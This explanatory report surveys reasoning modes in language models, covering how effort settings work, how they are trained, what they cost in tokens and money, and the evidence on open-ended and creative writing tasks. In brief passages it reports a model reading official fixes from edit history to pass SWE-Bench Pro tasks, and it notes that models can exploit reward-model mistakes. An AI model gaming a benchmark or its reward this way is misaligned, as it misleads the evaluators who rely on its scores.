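# Reasoning modes in language models on tasks without a single correct answer: token cost, quality and when step-by-step reasoning hurts

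## What a reasoning mode is, and which tasks have no single correct answer

A reasoning mode is a trained behaviour of a large language model. When the mode is on, the model writes out intermediate working, which researchers call chain-of-thought, before it gives its answer. Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. They produce one token at a time, and each depends on all the tokens before it, so the working becomes part of the input for whatever follows. Chain-of-thought has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where people can check whether an answer is right. People also use these models to write stories, summarise reports, translate letters, sort social media posts and answer vague questions. Such requests often have many acceptable answers, or people disagree about which answers are acceptable, and it is less clear what the extra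 working achieves. Providers bill for reasoning tokens as output even when the user cannot see them.

### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning modes

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, traces it to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write intermediate steps in ordinary language, and Kojima and colleagues did so with only the instruction to "think step by step". Prompted reasoning needs no special model. A developer can ask for it in a sentence or build it into the output format, for instance by making the model fill in a "reason" field before a "label" field. The reasoning appears as visible text, but Anand and colleagues note that it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

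A model with a reasoning mode has been trained to work through a task in steps, so the user does not have to ask for them. OpenAI's o1 popularised the idea in late 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 about four months later, along with its training recipe. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the task, and warns readers not to take the word "reasoning" literally. The model writes the trace between an opening and a closing marker, and the provider's software separates it from the answer. Many providers hide the trace from users.

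### How a mode is switched

Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, is a useful example because its developers published how its reasoning modes work. Before any chat model receives a conversation, software wraps the messages in a fixed template. With reasoning on, Qwen3 starts its turn by opening a reasoning block and writing in it. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty, closed block, and the model goes on to write the answer. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), the team trained the model to do this by fine-tuning it on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty block. A user can also switch modes by typing a flag into a message, and if a conversation contains several flags, the last one counts. Both modes use the same weights. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction-following,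 compares the two modes in Qwen3 by changing only the template signal.

Qwen3 also accepts a thinking budget, a limit on how many tokens of reasoning the model may write. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software cuts it off, inserts a statement that time is short and the model must answer now, and closes the reasoning block. The model then answers from the reasoning it has written so far. This ability appeared once the model could handle both modes; Qwen did not train it directly.

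A thinking budget of zero is not always the same as switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that take images, video and sound as well as text, 13 of which had an official thinking mode. For the Qwen3.5 models, an empty thought and the off switch give identical prompts. The prompts differ for Qwen3.8-27B, which has an extra line that sets the effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, which have a thinking flag. When the researchers kept the thinking prompt but emptied the thought, these models lost 2.0 to 6.4 points of accuracy on image and video questions compared with switching thinking off.

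Most current models offer several strengths of reasoning, known as effort settings. The names vary a good deal. T-Systems, a German IT company that hosts other firms' models, lists these among others:

| Model | Effort settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | none, low, medium, high, xhigh | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh | medium |
| GPT-OSS 120B | low, medium, high | medium |
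| Mistral Small 4 | none, high | none |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | none, low, medium, xhigh | low |

Some scales add a "max" level, which *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes as "slowest and dearest". Others use numbers. According to Thinking Machines' *thinking effort* page, its Inkling model accepts any value from 0 up to but not including 1, with a default of 0.9, and the software passes the value to the model in a system message (an instruction that comes before the user's).

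Developers can train such settings by using a length penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The penalty lowers the score for every token used, so under a heavy penalty a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes three modes (Non-think, Think High and Think Max), each trained with its own length penalty and context window. Think Max also gets an extra instruction at the start of the system message. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a later model whose effort control was also trained through reinforcement learning, with an exponential penalty on tokens. In this kind of training, the model learns to associate each effort label with a typical amount of reasoning. Unlike a thinking budget, an effort setting doesn't guarantee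 a particular token count, and there is no reason to expect "high" on one model to match "high" on another.

Switching the mode off does not necessarily stop the reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions and used a judge model (a language model that scores other models' output) to look for explicit inference in the visible text before the answer. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. The judge's labels matched human annotators' labels 98.8% of the time, so the finding is probably not an artefact of the judging. The open-ended questions called for free-form answers that were still right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to stories. Across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, strict instructions to give only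 the answer raised the share of bare answers from near zero to roughly 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points.

This complicates any comparison between reasoning on and reasoning off, because a model with reasoning off has often done a shorter version of the reasoning in its visible answer. It also affects the token multiplier, which is the number of tokens a model generates with reasoning on divided by the number with it off, on the same task. If a model writes 1,200 tokens with reasoning on and 300 with it off, the multiplier is 4, even if 200 of those 300 were visible working.

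### How models learn to reason

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this combination to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured output that mixed languages.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the form of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program can be a symbolic algebra checker for mathematics, and a compiler or a set of tests for code. Raschka explains that in DeepSeek-R1's training the reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning trace. Training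 needs a very large number of scored attempts, which is practical because no person has to read them. RLVR therefore needs answers that a program can check, and no program can score whether a story is good. Qwen accordingly removed prompts that were hard to verify, including requests for general text generation, from the worked examples that started Qwen3's reasoning training. The reinforcement learning stage then used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. After 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had risen from 70.1 to 85.1.

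Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way of using such rewards to train a model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores them against each other. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, with a cap on how much one update can change the model. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. GRPO can use rewards from any source, including a score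 for style or a test result.

For tasks that no program can check, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the main model trains on those predictions. Qwen used a reward model in the last stage of Qwen3's training, alongside rule-based checks and a judge model that scored answers against a reference. For open-ended requests, Qwen said it aimed to improve helpfulness, engagement and style. A reward model can score answers to almost any request, but it only estimates people's preferences, and a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

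Qwen3 was fine-tuned on examples with and without reasoning to combine the two modes. The examples with reasoning came from the checkable problems, while those without included creative writing and role-play. The team also raised the share of translation tasks to help with less common languages. Other developers may mix their data differently.

### Three kinds of task without a single correct answer

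An open-ended task, such as writing a short story about a lighthouse keeper, can have thousands of acceptable answers, and quality might mean originality, good prose, or following the brief. The oldest automatic measure counts how many words and word sequences the output shares with a reference text written by a person, as BLEU does for translation and ROUGE does for summaries. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it fails on paraphrase. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The panel turned the proposal down" mean much the same but share only the word "the". Overlap is therefore close to useless for judging fiction, though it is tolerable for translation, where good versions tend to resemble one another.

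The main alternatives are judge models and people. A judge model can score an output against a rubric, say from 1 to 5 for coherence, at very little cost. However, its scores may not match readers' preferences, and judge models are known to favour longer answers. This bias can affect comparisons between reasoning modes because reasoning can change an answer's length as well as its content. Human preference is a more direct measure. Readers compare two outputs side by side without knowing which is which, and researchers report how often readers prefer each one, with 50% meaning no difference.

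Some tasks ask for a judgement on which people differ, such as whether a post is hateful. Even with only two options, ten careful readers may split six to four. The simplest scoring method treats the majority's label as correct and counts how often the model matches it. Where one class is rare, researchers often prefer macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. If 5% of posts are hateful, a model that labels every post as not hateful is 95% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.49.

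Majority labels discard the disagreement, however. Another approach is to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human labels. For the post that six in ten readers found hateful, a model that puts the probability at 95% is correct under majority scoring but 35 points away from the human split. A model that puts it at 45% is wrong under majority scoring but only 15 points away. The two measures can easily rank a pair of models in opposite orders, so a claim that reasoning helps with such labels means little unless we know which measure the researchers used.

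Some questions have several readings or leave out facts needed to answer them. "Who won the World Cup last year?" could be about football, cricket or rugby, and the men's or the women's tournament. "Is this dose safe for my son?" has no useful answer without his weight and the name of the drug. A good response might ask for the missing fact, answer each reading, or decline to guess. Researchers can count how often a model's responses point out the ambiguity or missing fact, or compare each response with a list of acceptable readings. They also have to include clear questions, because otherwise a model that always outputs a request for clarification would get a perfect score.

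### Why steps might help less here

In the theoretical paper *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat answering a prompt as choosing one of many options. They show that the expected error scales as m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where m is the number of options, D the number of training examples, and d the intrinsic dimension of the input (roughly, how many independent ways inputs can vary). With more options, there are fewer examples of each, and the options are closer together, so the model has to draw finer distinctions.

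Chain-of-thought splits the choice of an answer into steps. A model that picks among m options at each of n steps can reach N = m^n answers, and its total error is at most the sum of the errors at the steps. Leaving out the factors common to both, the estimated error is N^(2/d) for answering directly and n × m^(2/d) for answering in steps. If d = 4, for example, and there are 10,000 possible answers, the estimated error is 100 for answering directly and about 13 for four steps of ten options. With only four possible answers, it is 2 for answering directly and about 2.8 for two steps of two options, so reasoning in steps does harm. On this account, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about seven when d = 4, and there is a best number of steps, beyond which more reasoning raises the error.

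The experiments fit this reasonably well. When Nadgir and colleagues varied the prompt to get longer or shorter reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors on two mathematics benchmarks at intermediate lengths. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on competition problems, though no length was clearly best on the hardest group. Nadgir and colleagues say these results do not prove that an optimal length exists.

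For tasks without a single correct answer, the argument's assumptions matter more than its formula. It assumes that each input has one correct output and that the model can already identify plausible next steps, so the difficulty lies in choosing among them. Mathematics fits these assumptions because it has an enormous variety of problems, each with very few valid answers. In creative writing, the acceptable answers are about as numerous as the possible requests, and Nadgir and colleagues say their framework may not fully capture it. This removes one reason to expect reasoning to help with stories, but it doesn't imply that reasoning harms them. Yes-or-no labels are a different case because two options leave hardly anything to divide, and where annotators disagree, there is no single correct output. These points about stories and labels extend the theory beyond what Nadgir and colleagues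 tested.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The first large body of evidence came from prompted reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested what they thought was a common belief, that chain-of-thought improves nearly any task involving reasoning. They started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice, and searched those for direct comparisons between a step-by-step prompt and a prompt for an immediate answer. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts of either type, they used the best of each type.

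Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues did not count that difference as an improvement, since chain-of-thought also used more computation.

They then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while scores on commonsense and reading questions barely changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Another experiment separated making a plan from carrying it out, and most of the benefit came from the second step, where the model keeps track of intermediate results. Giving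 the plan to a calculator-like program usually worked even better. This fits the decomposition theory fairly well and suggests why step-by-step reasoning might help little with writing a story or labelling hate speech, because neither involves much calculation to keep track of.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence on those tasks than its size suggests. It included text classification, such as hate speech detection, and text generation, but it grouped translation and dialogue with computer code in the generation category. It excluded results on rating scales, which researchers often use to score writing. Only one dataset in the paper's own tests, BiGGen Bench, required free-form responses. On that dataset, models planned each response before writing it, and a judge model scored the response without seeing the plan. Planning mildly increased the share of responses that scored at least 4 out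 of 5.

Sprague and colleagues also excluded models fine-tuned for chain-of-thought from the meta-analysis, and their own tests used ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Their paper came out in September 2024, the same month as the first version of o1. Its figures therefore measure the effect of asking an ordinary model to think step by step, and they can't be used to determine what a trained reasoning mode does.

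## How token use grows with the reasoning setting

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes, and reasoning counts as writing. The cost of a request is:

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) × output price

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. In the prices they recorded for eight models on 28 February 2026, an output token cost four to eight times as much as an input token.

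Suppose a model turns a 2,000-token document into a 300-token summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Ignoring the few tokens of the instruction, the costs in US cents are:

| Reasoning tokens | Input | Output | Total | Compared with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 2.87 | 3.7 times |
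| 6,000 | 0.35 | 8.82 | 9.17 | 11.9 times |

With 6,000 reasoning tokens, the model generates 21 times as many tokens, but the bill rises only 12-fold because the charge for reading the document stays the same. If the document had 50,000 tokens, the same amount of reasoning would slightly less than double the cost, from 9.2 to 17.6 cents. Reasoning adds proportionally more to the cost of short requests. Reading a 100-token post and writing a two-token label costs about 0.02 cents, and 500 tokens of reasoning would make that about 35 times as expensive.

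### Switching reasoning on in the same model

The increase in token use is easiest to interpret when both counts come from the same model weights. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) report that, on mathematics problems, switching reasoning on in Qwen-4B raised accuracy by 24.1% and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying token counts for several models in both modes on hard puzzles and competition mathematics. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gives them for Qwen3.5-27B in both modes on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

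| Model | Tasks | Tokens, reasoning off | Tokens, reasoning on | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Puzzles and competition mathematics | 1,943 | 13,072 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Puzzles and competition mathematics | 2,223 | 13,858 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Puzzles and competition mathematics | 1,501 | 12,057 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Puzzles and competition mathematics | 2,229 | 14,035 | 6.3 |
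| Qwen3.5-27B | MATH-500 | 1,664 | 8,003 | 4.8 |

The last multiplier is slightly too low because the 8,003 tokens include only the reasoning, not the answer that followed. On the puzzles and competition problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7%. The gain is this large partly because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only kinds of task on which a small model with reasoning clearly beat a much larger one without it.

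The other half of *OptimalThinkingBench* consists of simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Models with reasoning on wrote between 154 (GPT-OSS-120B) and 3,303 (Magistral Small) reasoning tokens per question, and many wrote more than a thousand, although the questions hardly needed any reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,588, and its accuracy rose from 95.9% to 98.1%. A large gain was impossible because Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if a model without reasoning answered it correctly in all eight attempts.

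The "off" token count includes any visible working, and the amount varies by task. Lei and colleagues found that the type of question affected visible working more than the switch did. It was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. When they rewrote the same questions to include candidate answers, the models were more likely to answer without showing any working. Multipliers are therefore hard to compare across different kinds of task. In the labelling example above, where the visible answer is two tokens, 500 reasoning tokens give a multiplier of 251. The same 500 tokens would give a far smaller multiplier on an open-ended question, because the visible answer is longer.

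### Longer inputs, shorter reasoning

The amount of reasoning also depends on what else is in the input. Rodionov and colleagues placed a long passage of Shakespeare before each MATH-500 problem. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell by 53%, from 8,003 to 3,762 tokens, while its replies with reasoning off fell by only 19%, from 1,664 to 1,348. The ratio between the two dropped from 4.8 to 2.8. Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning by 18%. An earlier, unrelated problem in the same conversation usually had a similar effect, and in the most extreme case it cut Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning on science questions by 74%.

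Most of the reasoning the model left out was checking done after it had reached a candidate answer. With the Shakespeare text before the problem, Qwen3-32B used 12.4% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36.1% fewer after that. Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning that was nearly finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model generate 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the input held only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also held 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, although the preceding reasoning was identical. On olympiad-level problems, the long input lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a closer test of two other models, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard problems.

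Some checking is unnecessary, though. In one trace examined by Zeng and colleagues, an early "Wait" led the model to identify a misreading of the problem. A later "Wait" led it to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. They retrained Qwen-8B with a form of GRPO that discourages low-confidence tokens in overlong reasoning. The average response on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%.

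The Shakespeare result suggests that reasoning token counts from short mathematics prompts may be too high an estimate for summarising long documents. This is only a guess, because Rodionov and colleagues did not test summarising, and the Shakespeare passage was irrelevant to the problems, whereas a summary depends on the document.

### From low effort to high

The most detailed evidence on effort settings comes from *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), for which a team from Johns Hopkins University, Together AI and Cornell University ran eight models at three to five settings each, with the same tasks and prompts throughout. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), need only a single reply. In the other two, Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (44 of its software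 repairs), the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many calls. At each setting, each model attempted every mathematics problem ten times and every science question four times, but the team could afford only one run of each agent task.

Higher effort usually raised the overall score, and the first increase often raised it most. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.6-terra was right in 7.3% of attempts with effort set to "none", 89.7% at "low" and 97.0% at "xhigh".

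On tasks that a model solved at every setting, and so didn't need the extra effort, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Most of the increases were much smaller. Going from low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Easy tasks still cost far more at higher settings than at low effort, so the setting acted more like a multiplier on spending than a cap.

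Reasoning tokens were only part of the increase. An agent resends the task history with every call, so a longer run uses more input tokens as well as more output tokens. GPT-5.6-sol's average SWE-Bench Pro run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 calls, and its input charge rose from $0.17 to $0.60. This rise made up about 44% of the extra cost.

The same mechanism explains why GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much at "none" as at "low" on tasks it solved at every setting. Without reasoning, it made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4, and its input charge rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258. If each call adds about the same amount of text to the history, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Four times as many calls would then mean about 16 times as much input, and the actual input charge rose about 12-fold. This effect occurs only in tasks with many calls, so it does not apply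 to a single request for a summary or a label.

Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When effort rose from high to xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. This is weak evidence that xhigh is worse. With one run per task, a model can fail a task through bad luck, and 13 fair coin tosses will split eight to five or more unevenly over half the time. The team acknowledges this and calls such cases "observed reversals" rather than real declines.

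As a check, the team analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at the high setting and 85 at xhigh, but losses like these were about as frequent as chance would produce. The results supported the cost finding more strongly, since the average cost of tasks that were always solved rose with every step up in effort for all five models.

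Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from the model looking up the answer. The original files included each project's edit history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

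Reasoning takes time as well as money. The team valued a user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. On that basis, a SWE-Bench Pro task that was always solved cost $4.62 with GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh, of which only $1.24 was the provider's charge. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it probably overstates the cost of long runs.

Models given a thinking budget often stop well short of the limit. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at the medium setting averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their budget. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.48 to 2.10 points of accuracy across four model families. Turning reasoning on had a larger effect for GPT-5.4, which gained 12.74 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10.

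### Why list prices mislead

People often choose a model by its price per token, which leaves out how many tokens it will write. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the total cost for every pair of models. In 21.8% of comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. In their second version, published in May 2026, the share was 32% across 12 sets of tasks, some of them for agents.

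One mathematics problem from the first version shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved it with similar methods and visible answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much, even though its output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without the reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals among the 28 pairs fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set of tasks.

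In the paper's most dramatic comparison, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one knowledge test, despite its lower list price. That gap is largely the cost of reasoning, because Gemini ran with reasoning on and Haiku ran with it off. On the same test, the costs of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning on, differed by a factor of 6.2.

The same request to the same model can use very different numbers of reasoning tokens. Chen and colleagues ran each of 60 competition mathematics problems six times on each of three models. The run with the most reasoning tokens used on average 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and the largest ratio, with GPT-5 Mini, was 9.7. They did not repeat the test on other kinds of task. The variation averages out over thousands of requests, but the cost of any one request is hard to predict.

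Models differ in what they do when a request leaves out the effort setting. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) lists the defaults as compiled in July 2026. The GPT-5.6 models run at medium effort. Claude Fable 5 runs at high effort, and the user cannot switch thinking off. Claude Opus 4.8 also defaults to high effort, according to its documentation, but thinking stays off unless the user asks for it. Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort with adaptive thinking, in which the model varies how much it thinks from one request to the next. A developer who swaps one of these models for another and leaves the setting blank may therefore switch reasoning on or off by accident.

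Moon then tested whether asking Sonnet 5 for high effort differs from leaving the setting out, which the documentation describes as equivalent. Moon sent each version five times for each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Calls cost 8.0 cents on average with explicit high effort and 7.0 cents with the default, a difference of about a cent (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). The model answered 139 of 150 calls correctly with the explicit setting and 137 with the default. The median costs were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the gap came mostly from a few expensive calls. Moon also always queued the explicit request before the default one, and so cannot rule out an effect of order. The experiment is better evidence that these costs are noisy than that the two requests really differ.

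On one of the 30 problems, five identical calls with explicit high effort ranged in cost from $0.0006 to $0.39, a factor of about 600. The only expensive call was also the only correct one. Moon chose this problem after seeing the results, so it does not show how often such large differences occur.

### Chat, writing and advice

Nearly all of these figures come from mathematics, science questions, puzzles and software, where an answer key or a program can check the result. The main exception is ArenaHard, a set of 750 open-ended chat prompts included in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. The averages below are the paper's totals divided by the number of prompts. The last column gives the cost of the reasoning tokens at the February 2026 output prices.

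| Model | Reasoning tokens per chat prompt | Reasoning tokens per competition mathematics problem | Reasoning as share of chat bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,360 | 5,350 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,450 | 6,480 | 54% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1,520 | 4,530 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,750 | 10,770 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,780 | 16,570 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,210 | 16,120 | 71% |

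All seven models used fewer reasoning tokens on chat than on mathematics, but still well over a thousand per prompt. GPT-5.2's average was close to the 1,500 tokens in the summary example. The models also differed less on chat, where the highest average was 2.4 times the lowest, compared with about eight times on mathematics. That may be why list prices were least misleading on chat, with reversals in only three of the 28 pairs.

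Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one setting, so these numbers allow only a rough estimate of how much reasoning multiplies token use in chat. If the visible replies would have been just as long without reasoning, the multiplier was about 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for MiniMax-M2.5. That assumption could easily be wrong, because models may write out their working in the reply when reasoning is off.

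Chen and colleagues do not report separate token counts for writing or advice, and they did not assess the quality of the replies. The effort study and Moon's experiment included no writing or advice prompts. These studies therefore do not show how many tokens a model uses on a short story or a personal dilemma at low and high effort.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) comes somewhat closer to everyday work. Its 820 problems include analysis, planning and professional communication, and judge models score 528 of them against detailed rubrics. Patel and colleagues ran 11 models at several reasoning levels. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 points of ability between low and high, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about three points, but GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 points from high to x-high, well within the margin of error. Token use also rose roughly exponentially with a problem's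 difficulty, which suggests that a difficult request would use more tokens than an easy one even at a fixed setting. However, reviewers removed any problem with more than one valid reading, so the benchmark excludes the ambiguity that makes many everyday requests hard to score.

Investment choices have no known correct answer when they are made, though their returns can be measured later. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested language models on choosing investments at different effort settings. More effort used more tokens and changed which investments the models picked, but returns after costs did not rise steadily with effort. DeepSeek's model did no better at maximum effort than with no reasoning. Returns are noisy, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

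## Creative and long-form writing with reasoning on and off

Switching reasoning on barely changes the scores that judge models give to long-form writing. The most direct evidence is a pilot study in *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, April 2026), which tested the same models with and without reasoning on two writing benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. Each cell in the table of results gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it.

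| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The largest gain on writing is 0.9 points, while the smallest gain on AIME 25 is 43.6. Only the Qwen3-8B row isolates the effect of reasoning, because it keeps the same weights and changes only the system prompt. The second row compares two separately trained models and the third compares two DeepSeek releases, so other differences in training could hide or exaggerate an effect.

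Judge models scored all the writing. WritingBench uses its own fine-tuned critic model, which scores each response on five criteria chosen for that task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the HelloBench responses. The results cover long-form writing in general, not only fiction, although Liu and colleagues call both benchmarks creative writing. WritingBench's roughly 1,200 tasks also include business, legal and technical documents, and HelloBench includes question answering, chat and summaries.

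Points on a judge's scale and percentage points of solved problems are different units, so the gains in writing and mathematics can't be compared directly. It is more useful to compare the writing gain from reasoning with the gain from a larger model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B scored 67.4 on WritingBench and Qwen3-8B scored 71.8. Doubling the model's size raised the score about seven times as much as switching reasoning on, so the benchmark can detect differences in quality. All six writing scores rose with reasoning on, which suggests a small real benefit, but the paper gives no margins of error and a gain of 0.2 points is too small to interpret.

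### What the models write while they reason

To find out why the gains were so small, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort passages from three models' reasoning traces into five types: setting subgoals, checking an answer, backtracking after an error, working backwards from the goal, and summarising progress. They also had it judge whether each passage had helped the model reach a correct answer or, for writing, a high score on a rubric.

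Much of the benefit of reasoning on MATH-500 came from checking and backtracking, but the WritingBench traces contained hardly any of either. They consisted mainly of subgoals, like "First, I'll describe the setting, then I'll introduce the conflict". The models planned a text and then wrote it without revising a draft. Planning alone may help a little, since Sprague and colleagues found that a written plan mildly improved free-form responses from ordinary chat models.

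One might expect this pattern from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for catching its own arithmetic slip but not for noticing a dull second paragraph. But the trace analysis can't establish that missing checks cause the small gains. Perhaps a draft contains fewer mistakes that a model can find, in which case more checking would use more tokens and barely improve the writing.

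### Training a model to revise its drafts

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by training models to check and revise. They divide text quality into matters of taste, which nobody can verify, and faults that a judge model can identify, such as repetition, factual errors or a missing part of the request. They assume that a model can find and fix such faults much as it fixes a wrong step in a proof.

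They began with about 30,000 requests for creative writing and research reports. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric listing the key points a response should cover and general qualities such as clarity and depth. They then kept the requests on which Qwen3-30B-A3B fell furthest short of a reference answer, using 3,000 for fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

A writer model and a judge model produced the fine-tuning examples. The writer drafted a response, and the judge scored it against the rubric and listed its faults. The writer then rephrased this criticism as its own train of thought, which the prompts encouraged with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft accordingly. If the judge gave the new draft a higher score, the round stayed in the training data. The loop ran for at most three rounds and stopped early if the score passed a threshold.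 In the finished example, the reasoning block contains the first plan, the first draft and the successful reflections, and the last draft is the answer. A model fine-tuned on such examples learns to produce both the criticism and the revision without a judge.

One example is a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary week. The first reflection identifies a real error, a celebrity appearance from 14:00 to 16:00 that clashes with a light show running from 12:00 to 20:00 in the same plaza, and the revision moves the show to the evening. Most of the later reflections add material, including staff duties, more brands, a backup for the technology and numerical targets. The average score rises from 6.6 to 9.4 out of 10.

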